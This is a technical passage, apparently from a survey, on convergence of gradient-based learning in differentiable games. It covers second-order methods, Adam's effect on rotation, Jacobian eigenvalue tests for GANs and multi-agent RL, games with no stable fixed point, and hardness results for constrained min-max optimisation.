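The calculation of XJ = S does not use the zero-sum assumption, so in a general game the same direction still attracts play to strictly symmetric stable points and repels it from any point where S has a negative eigenvalue. It therefore repels play from some Nash equilibria, such as the origin when J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]].

Inverting J at every step would take too much computation for a neural network. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore keep an auxiliary vector v and update it by gradient descent on ‖Jv − ξ‖² plus a small penalty on the size of v, while the players follow ½(ξ + Jᵀv). The vector must adapt much faster than the players' parameters. Each step needs a few Jacobian-vector products, as SGA does, but v can take many steps to converge if J is close to singular. Until it does, the players follow something close to gradient play. In one published run,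 the players began to circle a non-Nash point and left only after v had converged.

The method has conditions attached. The losses need three continuous derivatives, the gradients must not change too fast, play must remain bounded, and no eigenvalue of J may have a zero real part at a fixed point. That last condition is slightly too weak to exclude every non-Nash limit. Take

f = x³/3 + xy − y²/2,

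where player 1 minimises f and player 2 maximises it. At the origin, J = [[0, 1], [−1, 1]] satisfies the condition, but player 1 could lower f by making x negative. Near the origin, the idealised dynamics are approximately dx/dt = −2x² and dy/dt = x² − y, so play that starts at a small positive x converges to this non-Nash point. Requiring the own-curvature blocks to be invertible as well closes the gap.

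Curvature exploitation, which Adolphs and colleagues also published in 2019, adds an extra step when a player's own-curvature block has a negative eigenvalue. The step follows the corresponding eigenvector in the direction in which that player's loss falls, and it does not shrink to zero with the gradient. In the example with J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]], the step would still move player 2 along y at the origin, so the origin would no longer be a fixed point of the algorithm.

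### Second-order methods for zero-sum games

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, add a convergence rate, which neither of those methods has. Their Discrete-time Nash Dynamics (DND) moves the players by

−α[JᵀJ(J + Jᵀ + B) + E]⁻¹Jᵀξ.

The matrix E keeps the inverse well defined and vanishes at fixed points. B adds a constant b, greater than ½, to the block of any player whose own-curvature block is positive definite. At a fixed point the linearisation of the bracketed expression times Jᵀξ reduces to (2S + B)⁻¹z. A displacement along a direction with own curvature s is therefore multiplied at each step by

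1 − α/(2s + b),

without b if the player's block has a negative eigenvalue. At a differential Nash equilibrium every such factor is between −1 and 1 for α ≤ 1, so the method converges. If a player has a direction with s < 0, the factor is greater than 1 and play moves away.

The printed condition requires the maximising player's constant to be below −½, which appears to be a sign error. If the player's own curvature were ¼ and the constant were −0.6, the factor would be 1 + 10α, and a Nash equilibrium would repel the method.

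The factors also show that DND is slowest in the steepest directions, unlike gradient descent. For example, if player 1 has curvatures of 1 and 100, player 2 has a curvature of 1, b = 0.6 and α = 1, the factors are 0.62 and 0.995. Gupta and colleagues state a rate that uses only each player's smallest curvature and omits b. That rate would be 0.5 here, which greatly overstates the speed of convergence.

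A faster variant, SecOND, starts with a modified Gauss–Newton method, which approximates the curvature of ½‖ξ‖² to take large steps towards a zero of ξ. Once the steps become short, it checks whether the players' own curvatures satisfy the Nash test. If they do not, it switches to DND to escape. A third version projects the players' parameters onto a convex set and, if it converges, finds a local equilibrium under those constraints.

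All three versions assume that there are three continuous derivatives and that J and both own-curvature blocks are invertible at every fixed point. They also assume that Jᵀξ is zero only where ξ is zero, which rules out minima of ½‖ξ‖² that are not fixed points. This is a strong global assumption, and local symplectic surgery needs a similar one unless it includes an extra time-varying term.

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods from 10,000 random starts on a two-parameter game with three local Nash equilibria and one non-Nash point that attracts gradient play. SecOND needed fewer iterations than gradient play or local symplectic surgery, and about as many as DND, though it was slower than DND when it first moved towards the non-Nash point. The researchers could not get curvature exploitation to converge reliably. Iteration counts understate the computation SecOND needs, however, because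 each iteration involves solving a linear system. With d parameters and a dense matrix, that takes on the order of d³ operations, which is trivial for two parameters but infeasible for a large network.

### What Adam does to rotation

In practice, people usually train adversarial networks with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each gradient component and divides it by the root of a running average of its square. The parameter β, called momentum, determines how long past gradients count. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, approximate Adam by a differential equation and linearise it at a local Nash equilibrium. In terms of J, each eigenvalue μ becomes

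μ + ½η((1 + β)/(1 − β))μ²,

apart from a positive factor. Here η = h/√ε, where h is Adam's step size and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero.

For an eigenvalue μ = p + iq, the real part of μ² is p² − q². When rotation dominates, |q| exceeds |p|, so this real part is negative and the μ² term weakens the attraction. More momentum weakens it further, while SGA and LookAhead strengthen it. When S is zero, LookAhead subtracts a multiple of μ² and Adam adds one. For J = [[1, 10], [−10, 1]], the model predicts convergence without momentum for η below about 0.020, close to the exact bound of 0.0198 for gradient play. The limit falls to about 0.001 with β = 0.9, a common choice, and rises to about 0.06 with β = −0.5.

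If p is zero, no choice of parameters helps. Feng and colleagues prove that Adam always diverges on bilinear games, such as the one with losses xy and −xy. By contrast, when a single network minimises one loss, more momentum tends to allow larger steps. Advice about Adam from ordinary training can therefore be the opposite of what works in adversarial training.

The analysis assumes exact gradients. With h = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, η is then 10, far above any of these limits, but noise in real training keeps the average squared gradient away from zero and so makes the effective step much smaller. Feng and colleagues' experiments on adversarial networks with noisy gradients still agreed with their predictions about the direction of the momentum effect.

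### Guarantees from any starting point

The convergence guarantees above apply to starts near the fixed point. A global guarantee needs an assumption about the whole game. One candidate is the n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant m > 0 such that

½‖∇ᵢℓᵢ(w)‖² ≥ m(ℓᵢ(w) − min ℓᵢ)

for every player i and every w, where the minimum is over player i's own parameters. It does not require convexity. It says that a player with a small gradient has little to gain by moving alone, so every fixed point is a global Nash equilibrium.

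In a potential game, this leads to a global result for plain gradient play. Suppose the potential φ is bounded below and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. With a step size α < 2/L, each step lowers φ by at least α(1 − αL/2)‖ξ‖². Because φ is bounded below, ξ must approach zero from every starting point. Player i can gain at most ‖∇ᵢℓᵢ‖²/(2m) by moving alone, so every player's possible gain also approaches zero.

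The condition is not enough by itself. The shared loss ½x² + 2xy + ½y² satisfies it with m = 1 but has no lower bound, and gradient play diverges from almost every starting point.

### Experiments on adversarial networks

Most of the experiments in 2018 and 2019 tested whether a small generative adversarial network could learn a simple mixture of Gaussian distributions. In Letcher and colleagues' tests, the data formed 16 clusters in a 4 × 4 grid. Gradient play produced samples from only a few clusters and later hopped between them, whereas SGA, consensus optimisation, LOLA and SOS covered all 16. LookAhead eventually did too, but very slowly. Mazumdar and colleagues found that local symplectic surgery learned a ring of eight clusters that gradient play failed to learn.

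These results are good evidence that rotation was an obstacle in training. They are weaker evidence for choosing between the adjusted methods, because the networks were tiny and the researchers tuned the learning rates on the same task. The researchers also measured sample quality, which does not show whether training had reached a symmetric stable point, a Nash equilibrium or neither.

### The algorithms compared

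In the table, d is the total number of parameters, and a "product" is one multiplication of J, its transpose or an own-curvature block by a vector. Except where noted, the guarantees are local and require small enough steps.

| algorithm | target | class of games | guarantee | cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient play | attracting points | any | converges to them; almost surely avoids strict saddles | one gradient per player |
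| optimistic gradient descent | fixed points surrounded by rotation | bilinear zero-sum | converges where gradient play spirals outwards | one gradient per player |
| SGA | symmetric stable points | any | converges if 0 < λ < 4/κ; avoids a given strict saddle if λ is small enough | gradients and two products |
| low-rank SGA | symmetric stable Nash equilibria | two-player | converges under extra assumptions | gradients, d² operations and d² memory |
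| consensus optimisation | symmetric stable points | any, but safest in zero-sum games | converges for every λ > 0, but can also converge to maxima and saddles | gradients and one product |
| LookAhead | symmetric stable points | any | converges to them; avoids strict saddles | gradients and one product |
| LOLA | low losses through shaping | any | none in general; can leave fixed points | gradients of every loss in all parameters, and products |
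| SOS | symmetric stable points, with shaping on the way | any | as for LookAhead; any limit is a fixed point | as for LOLA |
| local symplectic surgery | differential Nash equilibria | two-player zero-sum | only these attract, if the own-curvature blocks are invertible | gradients and a few products |
| curvature exploitation | differential Nash equilibria | two-player zero-sum | only these attract; no known rate | gradients, and products to find extreme eigenvectors |
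| DND and SecOND | differential Nash equilibria | two-player zero-sum | only these attract; linear rate near them | a linear system, about d³ operations if dense |
| Adam | local Nash equilibria | two-player zero-sum | converges to some if steps are small and momentum is low; diverges on bilinear games | one gradient per player |

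## Running the tests when the players are neural networks

Determining what kind of point two trained networks have reached requires running the tests on J, because good samples are not enough to tell. With a million parameters, J would take up four terabytes in single precision. But all the tests can use products of J with vectors instead of the full matrix, and these products are no larger than w.

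### Products without the matrix

Software for training networks computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. It can produce two kinds of product without ever forming J:

- Jv is the rate at which ξ changes as w moves in the direction v. Forward-mode differentiation carries this rate through the calculation of ξ.
- Jᵀv is the gradient of the single number ξ(w)ᵀv with respect to all the parameters, with v fixed. Ordinary backpropagation computes it.

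The program then computes the symmetric part's product with v as Sv = ½(Jv + Jᵀv). It computes Hᵢvᵢ, where Hᵢ is player i's own-curvature block, by differentiating (∇ᵢℓᵢ)ᵀvᵢ with respect to wᵢ alone.

Jv and Jᵀv are easy to confuse because they are equal when there is only one loss. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the formula for Jᵀv as if it were Jv. Their eigenvalues are unaffected because J and Jᵀ have the same ones, but the same mistake in computing Sv would give the wrong matrix. A quick check is that uᵀ(Jv) and vᵀ(Jᵀu) agree for random u and v.

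Letcher and colleagues count each product as one iteration of backpropagation, but counting matrix multiplications gives a higher figure. A forward pass needs about one matrix multiplication per layer, and a backward pass needs about two. Differentiating one matrix multiplication produces two more, so differentiating all three takes six, as many as three backward passes. The table's figures don't include computing ξ once.

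| quantity | products per iteration | approximate cost in backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| eigenvalues of J | Jv | 3 |
| smallest eigenvalue of S | Jv and Jᵀv | 6 |
| smallest eigenvalue of Hᵢ | Hᵢvᵢ | 3, through player i's loss only |

### From products to eigenvalues

The simplest method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to estimate the largest eigenvalue of a network's Hessian. Lanczos iteration needs fewer matrix-vector products because it uses all the vectors produced so far, not just the last. It starts with a random unit vector, multiplies it by S, removes the components along earlier vectors, rescales the result and repeats. After k steps, the k perpendicular unit vectors form the columns of a matrix Q. The extreme eigenvalues of the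 k × k matrix QᵀSQ approximate those of S.

The smallest eigenvalue of QᵀSQ equals uᵀSu for some unit vector u, so it cannot be below the smallest eigenvalue of S. Apart from rounding errors, a negative estimate proves that S has a negative eigenvalue, even if the iteration has not converged. If the estimate is positive, S may still have a negative eigenvalue that the iteration has not run long enough to detect. Suppose a network has a million parameters and the eigenvalues of S range from −0.01 to 1,000. From a typical random start, a standard bound guarantees a negative estimate after about 2,100 steps, but a few dozen steps could easily miss the negative eigenvalue. The same reasoning applies to Hᵢ.

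Arnoldi iteration is the version for matrices that are not symmetric, such as J. Its early estimates can be too high or too low. For J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]] and a start along (1, −1), the first estimate is −1, although both eigenvalues are 1. The iteration therefore has to run until ‖Jv − λv‖ is small, where λ is the estimated eigenvalue and v its unit eigenvector. Even then, a small error in J can change an eigenvalue's sign. Both eigenvalues of [[1, 100], [0, 1]] are 1, but changing the zero to 0.0121 makes them 2.1 and −0.1.

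Library routines often return the eigenvalues of largest magnitude by default. To look for a strict saddle, the user must ask for those with the smallest real parts.

### What goes wrong

Training usually stops where ξ is small but not zero. Such a point is not a Nash equilibrium, though there may be one nearby. To first order, the fixed point is at w − J⁻¹ξ, which can be far away if J is nearly singular. For example, a gradient of 0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.0001 puts it 10 units away. A program can solve Jδ = −ξ using only products with J, move the players by δ and check whether ‖ξ‖ falls sharply. If it doesn't, there may be no fixed point nearby. Berard and colleagues add that the norm must include every player's gradient, because one player's gradient can be near zero while another player is still moving.

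The step size can also keep the gradient from vanishing. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes how gradient descent on a single network often hovers where the step size times the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about 2. The displacement along that eigenvector then stays bounded but changes sign at every step. The symptom is a gradient that keeps changing sign along one direction.

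If the minibatch changes between products, each step of the iteration multiplies by a different matrix, so every product must use the same data and the same random inputs to the generator. In *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) similarly recommend using the same minibatch for both gradients when estimating second derivatives from their difference.

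Even with a fixed sample, the smallest eigenvalue is biased downwards, because noise makes some directions look worse than they are. Suppose the true S is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of zeros, and sampling adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.001 to its entries. The smallest eigenvalue of the noisy matrix is then about −0.2. A negative eigenvalue that moves towards zero as the sample grows is a sign of this bias. Finding the eigenvector u on one sample and computing uᵀSu on fresh data removes it.

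Trained networks also tend to have many eigenvalues near zero, whose signs may change with the sample or the numerical precision. With single-precision arithmetic and a largest eigenvalue of 1,000, rounding alone can hide the sign of any eigenvalue smaller than about 0.0001 in magnitude. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) for an input x, and these can make some eigenvalues exactly zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Unless the losses penalise large weights, any fixed point with such a unit in use therefore lies on a curve of fixed points, so J is singular. The point then cannot be symmetric stable, attracting or a differential Nash equilibrium in the strict sense. It is more useful to check whether the remaining eigenvalues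 have positive real parts, because gradient play from nearby then still converges to one of these equivalent points.

ReLUs have another drawback, which is that max(0, x) has no derivative at x = 0. Most software uses zero there and gives no warning. Take the loss

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − x² = |x| − x².

The point x = 0 is a strict local minimum, but automatic differentiation gives a gradient of 0 and a second derivative of −2 there, which suggests a maximum. This error can be detected by moving the player a short way along the suspect eigenvector in both directions and comparing the losses. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem.

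The eigenvalues of J describe gradient play. With an optimiser such as Adam, the matrix to check is the derivative of the whole update, including the running averages, and all its eigenvalues should lie inside the unit circle. If training settles at a point where J has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, the optimiser may be the reason. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) both apply the unit-circle test to generative adversarial networks (GANs) by calculation, not by measuring trained networks.

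### What Berard and colleagues measured

In 2019 it was unclear whether the rotation in toy games also occurred in realistic GANs. Berard and colleagues trained GANs on three datasets: 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. They used the original "non-saturating" loss (NSGAN) and WGAN-GP, which adds a penalty that limits how steep the discriminator can be. For each, they took the best-performing parameters, checked that ‖ξ‖ was small, and computed the eigenvalues of largest magnitude for J and for each network's own-curvature block.

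The eigenvalues of J had large imaginary parts, so rotation was strong. They lay close to the imaginary axis with NSGAN but spread further to the right with WGAN-GP, where attraction was therefore stronger. In most cases all the computed eigenvalues had positive real parts. An NSGAN trained on CIFAR10 with Adam was among the exceptions. Berard and colleagues report that one such unstable point performed about as well as the stable ones.

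A diagnostic that requires less computation, because it uses only gradients, also showed rotation. It tracks the cosine of the angle between ξ and the straight line from the initial parameters to the final ones. Near the final point, attraction makes the cosine change sign, while rotation produces a bump, which appeared for every GAN tested.

The generator's own-curvature block had negative eigenvalues on all three datasets and with both losses, so the generator was at a saddle of its own loss, not a minimum. The discriminator was also at a saddle of its own loss with NSGAN on CIFAR10. Berard and colleagues concluded that GANs converge to attracting points that are not local Nash equilibria and still produce good samples. They compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre because the saddle turns before the ball can roll off.

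The evidence against Nash equilibrium is the stronger part of this conclusion. At an exact fixed point, a single negative eigenvalue of an own-curvature block is enough to rule out both a local Nash equilibrium and symmetric stability. Some doubt remains because ξ was only approximately zero, the eigenvalues came from a subset of the data, and at least the networks for the Gaussian mixture used ReLUs.

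The evidence that the points are attracting is weaker, because the researchers computed only the largest eigenvalues, and any of the others could have a negative real part. For the same reason, finding no negative eigenvalues in the own-curvature blocks would not have proved that the points were Nash equilibria. Some runs also used unequal learning rates. For NSGAN on MNIST, the generator's learning rate was four times the discriminator's, so the relevant matrix for stability was ΛJ, where Λ contains the learning rates.

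### Later measurements on adversarial networks

Foglia and colleagues studied the whole update rather than J. They recorded the parameters of a GAN during training on MNIST, projected them onto 40 dimensions and fitted a matrix that maps each recorded point to the next. If the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is above 1, the fitted dynamics diverge. They compared Adam with two limited-memory versions of SGA, one of which averages past gradient differences.

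| learning rate | Adam | limited-memory SGA | version with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.81 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.001 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

These figures are poor evidence about stability. A factor of 1.48 per recorded step would multiply a displacement by about 10¹⁷ in 100 steps, yet the losses in that run were steady. One possible cause is that the fit, as described, has no constant term, so movement away from zero looks like divergence. For example, the sequence 0.1, 0.55, 0.775, 0.8875, 0.94375 halves its distance from 1 at every step, but fitting it this way gives a factor of 1.18.

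The SGA methods produced better images than Adam, but the adjustment may not be the reason. When Foglia and colleagues varied the strength of the adjustment, including setting it to zero, image quality hardly changed.

*UCD* (2025) judges equilibrium by how well the discriminator classifies images, rather than by curvature, because an optimal discriminator near an equilibrium should also be able to classify them. On 64 × 64 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correct class was among the discriminator's top three guesses only 10% of the time and among its top ten only 20%. This suggests that the generator was far from reproducing the data. But the generator need not reproduce the data at a local Nash equilibrium, so the test cannot show whether either network could lower its own loss.

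### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the losses are averages over randomly chosen actions, so programs usually differentiate a surrogate whose gradient is correct at the current policies but whose second derivatives may be wrong. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proves that for a standard first-order surrogate, the second derivatives between different agents are all zero. Differentiating it twice therefore makes every interaction block of J zero, and a strict saddle with J = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] could look like an attracting point.

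The own-curvature blocks can be wrong too, because changing a policy also changes which states the agents visit and how valuable their actions are. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) lists these effects as separate terms in the second derivative, along with a third term for the policy's own formula. The three terms can cancel. If every reward is 1, the total reward is constant and has no curvature, but the third term alone can grow in proportion to the number of agents. It is safer to estimate Jv by computing the policy gradients at w + εv and w − εv with the same random seeds and dividing their difference by 2ε.

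Large curvature may also be unrelated to the other agents. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that sample actions with spread σ. Under its assumptions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows like 1/σ² as the policy becomes more certain, so a tenfold fall in σ raises the eigenvalue a hundredfold.

Recent measurements in reinforcement learning mostly concern other matrices:

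- *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) computes exact second derivatives of trained critics, the networks that estimate how good an action is. The largest singular value of the mixed block ranged from 16 to 8,831 across six tasks. But these derivatives are with respect to states and actions, not parameters, so they cannot classify a fixed point.
- *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimates curvature for language models along a single direction, in a simplified model of the last layer. Upward curvature of the loss in one direction leaves all the others untested.

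Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, come closer to measuring the game itself. They fit a potential to the agents' updates at many sampled policies and treat the part that no potential can explain as cyclic. Following only the potential part improved average normalised returns on three tasks from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent environments, from 89.8% to 100% with one way of fitting the potential and to 95.8% with another. The cyclic energy was 0.074 with the first and 411 with the second. They give no figure for the unmodified method, so the comparison does not show that less cyclic energy leads to better returns. Even zero cyclic energy would not establish that the agents had reached a good point, since potential games also have saddles.

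None of these later works reports the smallest eigenvalue of S or of an own-curvature block for trained players. Berard and colleagues' results are therefore more direct evidence of the kind of point training reaches, but only for GANs of that period.

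## Games with no satisfactory fixed point

In some games, the only fixed points are ones that every player should leave, so a sensible algorithm has no suitable point to converge to. Training may therefore never settle, even with a good algorithm and a suitable step size.

### A market whose only fixed point repels

Letcher's 2020 paper on global convergence gives an example with two players, who control one number each. Their losses are

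ℓ₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)],

ℓ₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

This is a smooth market, because the interaction terms cancel. Both losses are coercive, which means that they grow without bound as (x, y) moves away to infinity in any direction. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put each player at a maximum of their own loss at the origin, and the terms xy and −xy give the players opposite incentives, which prevents other fixed points from forming. Letcher proves that the origin is the only one. The Jacobian there is

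J = [[−1, 1], [−1, −1]].

Its off-diagonal entries cancel in the symmetric part, which leaves S = −I, so the origin is symmetric unstable.

Any algorithm must therefore do one of four things in this game:

1. Its parameters are unbounded, and both losses grow without limit.
2. It converges to the origin.
3. It converges to a point that is not a fixed point of the game.
4. It stays bounded but never converges. Letcher calls this a cycle, although the motion need not repeat exactly.

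Letcher calls an algorithm "reasonable" if it meets two conditions. First, its update leaves w unchanged only where ξ(w) = 0. Second, for any symmetric unstable point and any bounded region, there are hyperparameters, such as a small enough step size, for which the algorithm reaches that point only from a measure-zero set of starting points in the region. An algorithm is "global" if, for suitable hyperparameters, it stays bounded and converges from any starting point in every game with coercive, analytic losses and an invertible Jacobian at each fixed point. (Analytic functions equal their power series near every point.) An algorithm with the first or fourth outcome is not global, and one with the second or third is not reasonable.

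Read literally, these definitions allow an algorithm to be reasonable with one choice of hyperparameters and global with another. Consensus optimisation, for example, avoids the origin of this game when its parameter λ is below ½ but converges to it from nearby when λ is above ½ and the steps are small. The theorem excludes a single setting that has both properties.

This cannot happen with a single coercive loss. Outside a large enough ball, the loss is higher than at the ball's centre, so its lowest value inside the ball is its lowest value anywhere. The gradient is zero at that minimum, and the loss can measure the progress of gradient descent. In the market, each loss also has a global minimum, but the minima are in different places, and at the minimum of ℓ₁ player 2 can still lower its own loss by moving. Letcher also proves that if a reasonable algorithm stays bounded in this game,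 no continuous function bounded below can measure its progress by falling at every step except at fixed points.

### Adding a stable point may not help

For his second theorem, Letcher changes the market inside a small disc around the origin. The origin is still the only fixed point, but its Jacobian becomes [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], which makes it strictly symmetric stable. The simultaneous gradient is unchanged outside the disc. Given an algorithm, a distribution of starting points and any ε > 0, Letcher makes the disc small enough that the algorithm cycles or diverges with probability at least 1 − ε.

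The proof holds for gradient play but not for every reasonable algorithm. It assumes that an algorithm that doesn't converge to the origin of the original market stays some distance away from it. A reasonable algorithm could instead search an ever finer grid until it could verify a stable fixed point, and it would eventually find the one in the disc. The new losses also have a crease along the edge of the disc, where they are not differentiable.

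### A zero-sum game in which ten methods cycle

The third theorem concerns the zero-sum game with

ℓ₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −ℓ₂.

The origin is again the only fixed point, with the same Jacobian. In the limit of very small steps, gradient play satisfies

dx/dt = x − y − x³, dy/dt = x + y − y³,

so half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate r² − x⁴ − y⁴, where r² = x² + y². Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance grows when r < 1 and shrinks when r > √2. Play ends up in the ring between these radii, which contains no fixed point, and a classical theorem about motion in the plane (Poincaré–Bendixson) says that it must approach a closed loop.

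Letcher proves that ten methods almost surely stay bounded without converging in this game if their step sizes and consensus optimisation's λ are small enough. These include gradient play, symplectic gradient adjustment, LookAhead, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping. Letcher ran the methods 1,000 times in the first market with step sizes of 0.01, and every run cycled.

### Attractors without fixed points

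These methods can still cycle when gradients are noisy. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) studied players with noisy gradients and shrinking step sizes. They proved that several methods eventually follow the same small-step dynamics. These methods include gradient play and extragradient, which takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient found there. If the shared dynamics have an attracting cycle, the methods converge to it from nearby with probability as close to 1 as desired.

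Their first example is almost the cyclic game xy against −xy. Player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises

f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

with ε small and positive. Half the squared distance from the origin grows at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Over a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so growth and shrinkage balance at r² = 4/3. Near that circle there is an attracting cycle, which traps even the methods that converge in the game without the extra term.

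This conclusion depends on small steps. With ε = 0.01 and a constant step size of 0.1, extragradient converges to the origin when started nearby, because the method's inward pull is stronger than the weak repulsion. Converging there is not obviously an improvement, since player 2 is at a maximum of their own loss.

In the second example,

f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6,

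an attracting point near (0.08, 0.41) lies inside a repelling cycle, and an attracting cycle surrounds both. Play from outside the inner cycle therefore never reaches the point. Hsieh and colleagues call the point a desirable solution, but player 2's own curvature there is about −0.37. It is attracting without being a local Nash equilibrium, and it is not a local minimax point when player 1 leads either.

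More complicated behaviour than cycling is possible. Balduzzi and colleagues point out in *Smooth Markets* that gradient play can produce any continuous-time dynamics. To reproduce dw/dt = v(w), where v is smooth enough, give each coordinate its own player and let player i's loss be minus the integral of vᵢ with respect to wᵢ. The Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, correspond to the losses

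5x² − 10xy, y²/2 − xy(28 − z) and (4/3)z² − xyz

for players who control x, y and z. Each loss is strictly convex in its player's own number, and all three fixed points are global Nash equilibria, but all three are also strict saddles, and play wanders chaotically. Letcher restricted the theorems to markets because global guarantees for all games would be too much to expect.

### Adversarial networks without a Nash equilibrium

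A game can also lack a satisfactory fixed point because it has no Nash equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this for several kinds of GAN when the generator cannot reproduce the data.

Suppose the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1, and the generator produces a normal distribution with mean u and standard deviation w ≤ 1. The discriminator assigns each number a score, which can change by at most 1 per unit, and maximizes the average score of the real data minus that of the generated numbers. The generator maximizes the average score of its output. Because the data are more spread out than the output, the discriminator's best choice is the score |x − x₀|, where x₀ = σu/(σ − w). The generator can then always raise its average score by moving u away from x₀, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium.

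Training can still converge. Suppose the generator moves from u = 0 to a small positive u. If the discriminator responds quickly, x₀ moves to the right of u, and the generator then does best by moving back towards zero. Training can settle at u = 0 and w = 1, the closest match to the data, even though the generator could improve by moving if the discriminator stayed fixed. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a "proximal equilibrium" to describe such cases, in which the discriminator may respond to the generator, but with a penalty for moving far.

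They also trained three standard GANs on each of two image collections for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases the generator's loss fell rapidly and its images got worse, so the runs had not ended at local Nash equilibria. The test doesn't show that they had reached fixed points, because the loss would also have fallen if the generator had still been moving. Berard and colleagues checked that ‖ξ‖ was small, so their measurements are better evidence of convergence to non-Nash points.

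### The difficulty of finding approximate solutions with constraints

In a zero-sum game whose parameters must stay in a bounded convex set, a weak kind of solution always exists. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, look for a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving alone by at most δ. If L bounds how fast the gradient changes and δ < √(2ε/L), Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point. When δ is comparable to the size of the set, there may be none, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard. For example, if one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both free to move anywhere between 0 and 1, no such point exists for small ε because the first player gains by moving closer to the second unless they nearly match, and then the second gains by moving away.

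The point guaranteed to exist may be useless as a solution. If we restrict Letcher's zero-sum game to the square where |x| and |y| are at most 2, its only exact fixed point is still the origin, where both players are at local maxima of their own losses. The origin still meets the guarantee's condition, because a player who moves by a small δ lowers their loss by only about δ²/2.

Even these weak solutions are hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a finite game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. They also proved that any method that can only query the loss's values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Minimising a single loss to the same local standard takes a number of queries proportional to L/ε.

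Their proof relied on joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that with different constraints for the two players, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the loss is bilinear. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) turned to independent constraints, which are more usual in machine learning, and proved hardness for equilibria where both players make the same choice. Four results in 2026 then covered independent constraints without that restriction:

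- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness when each parameter lies between 0 and 1.
- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.
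- In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) extended PPAD-hardness to quadratic losses.
- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is hard even with one number per player. Here the hardness is for CLS, the class of problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS.

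When each player chooses a single number, a grid search needs about 1/ε² queries, which is practical for moderate ε but not for very small ε. Kalavasis and colleagues show that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time. They also show that deterministic methods sometimes need at least about 1/√ε queries.

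All of these are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular GAN is hard to train.

### What changes without constraints

Kalavasis and colleagues note that, away from the boundary, a zero-sum game with losses f and −f has the same fixed points as minimising f. If there is no boundary and f is smooth and bounded below, both players can find an approximate fixed point in about 1/ε² steps by descending f together, even though this raises player 2's loss. The hardness results for boxes therefore do not carry over directly. Without constraints, the difficulty is that a fixed point may not exist or may be of the wrong kind, as in the games of Letcher and of Hsieh and colleagues.

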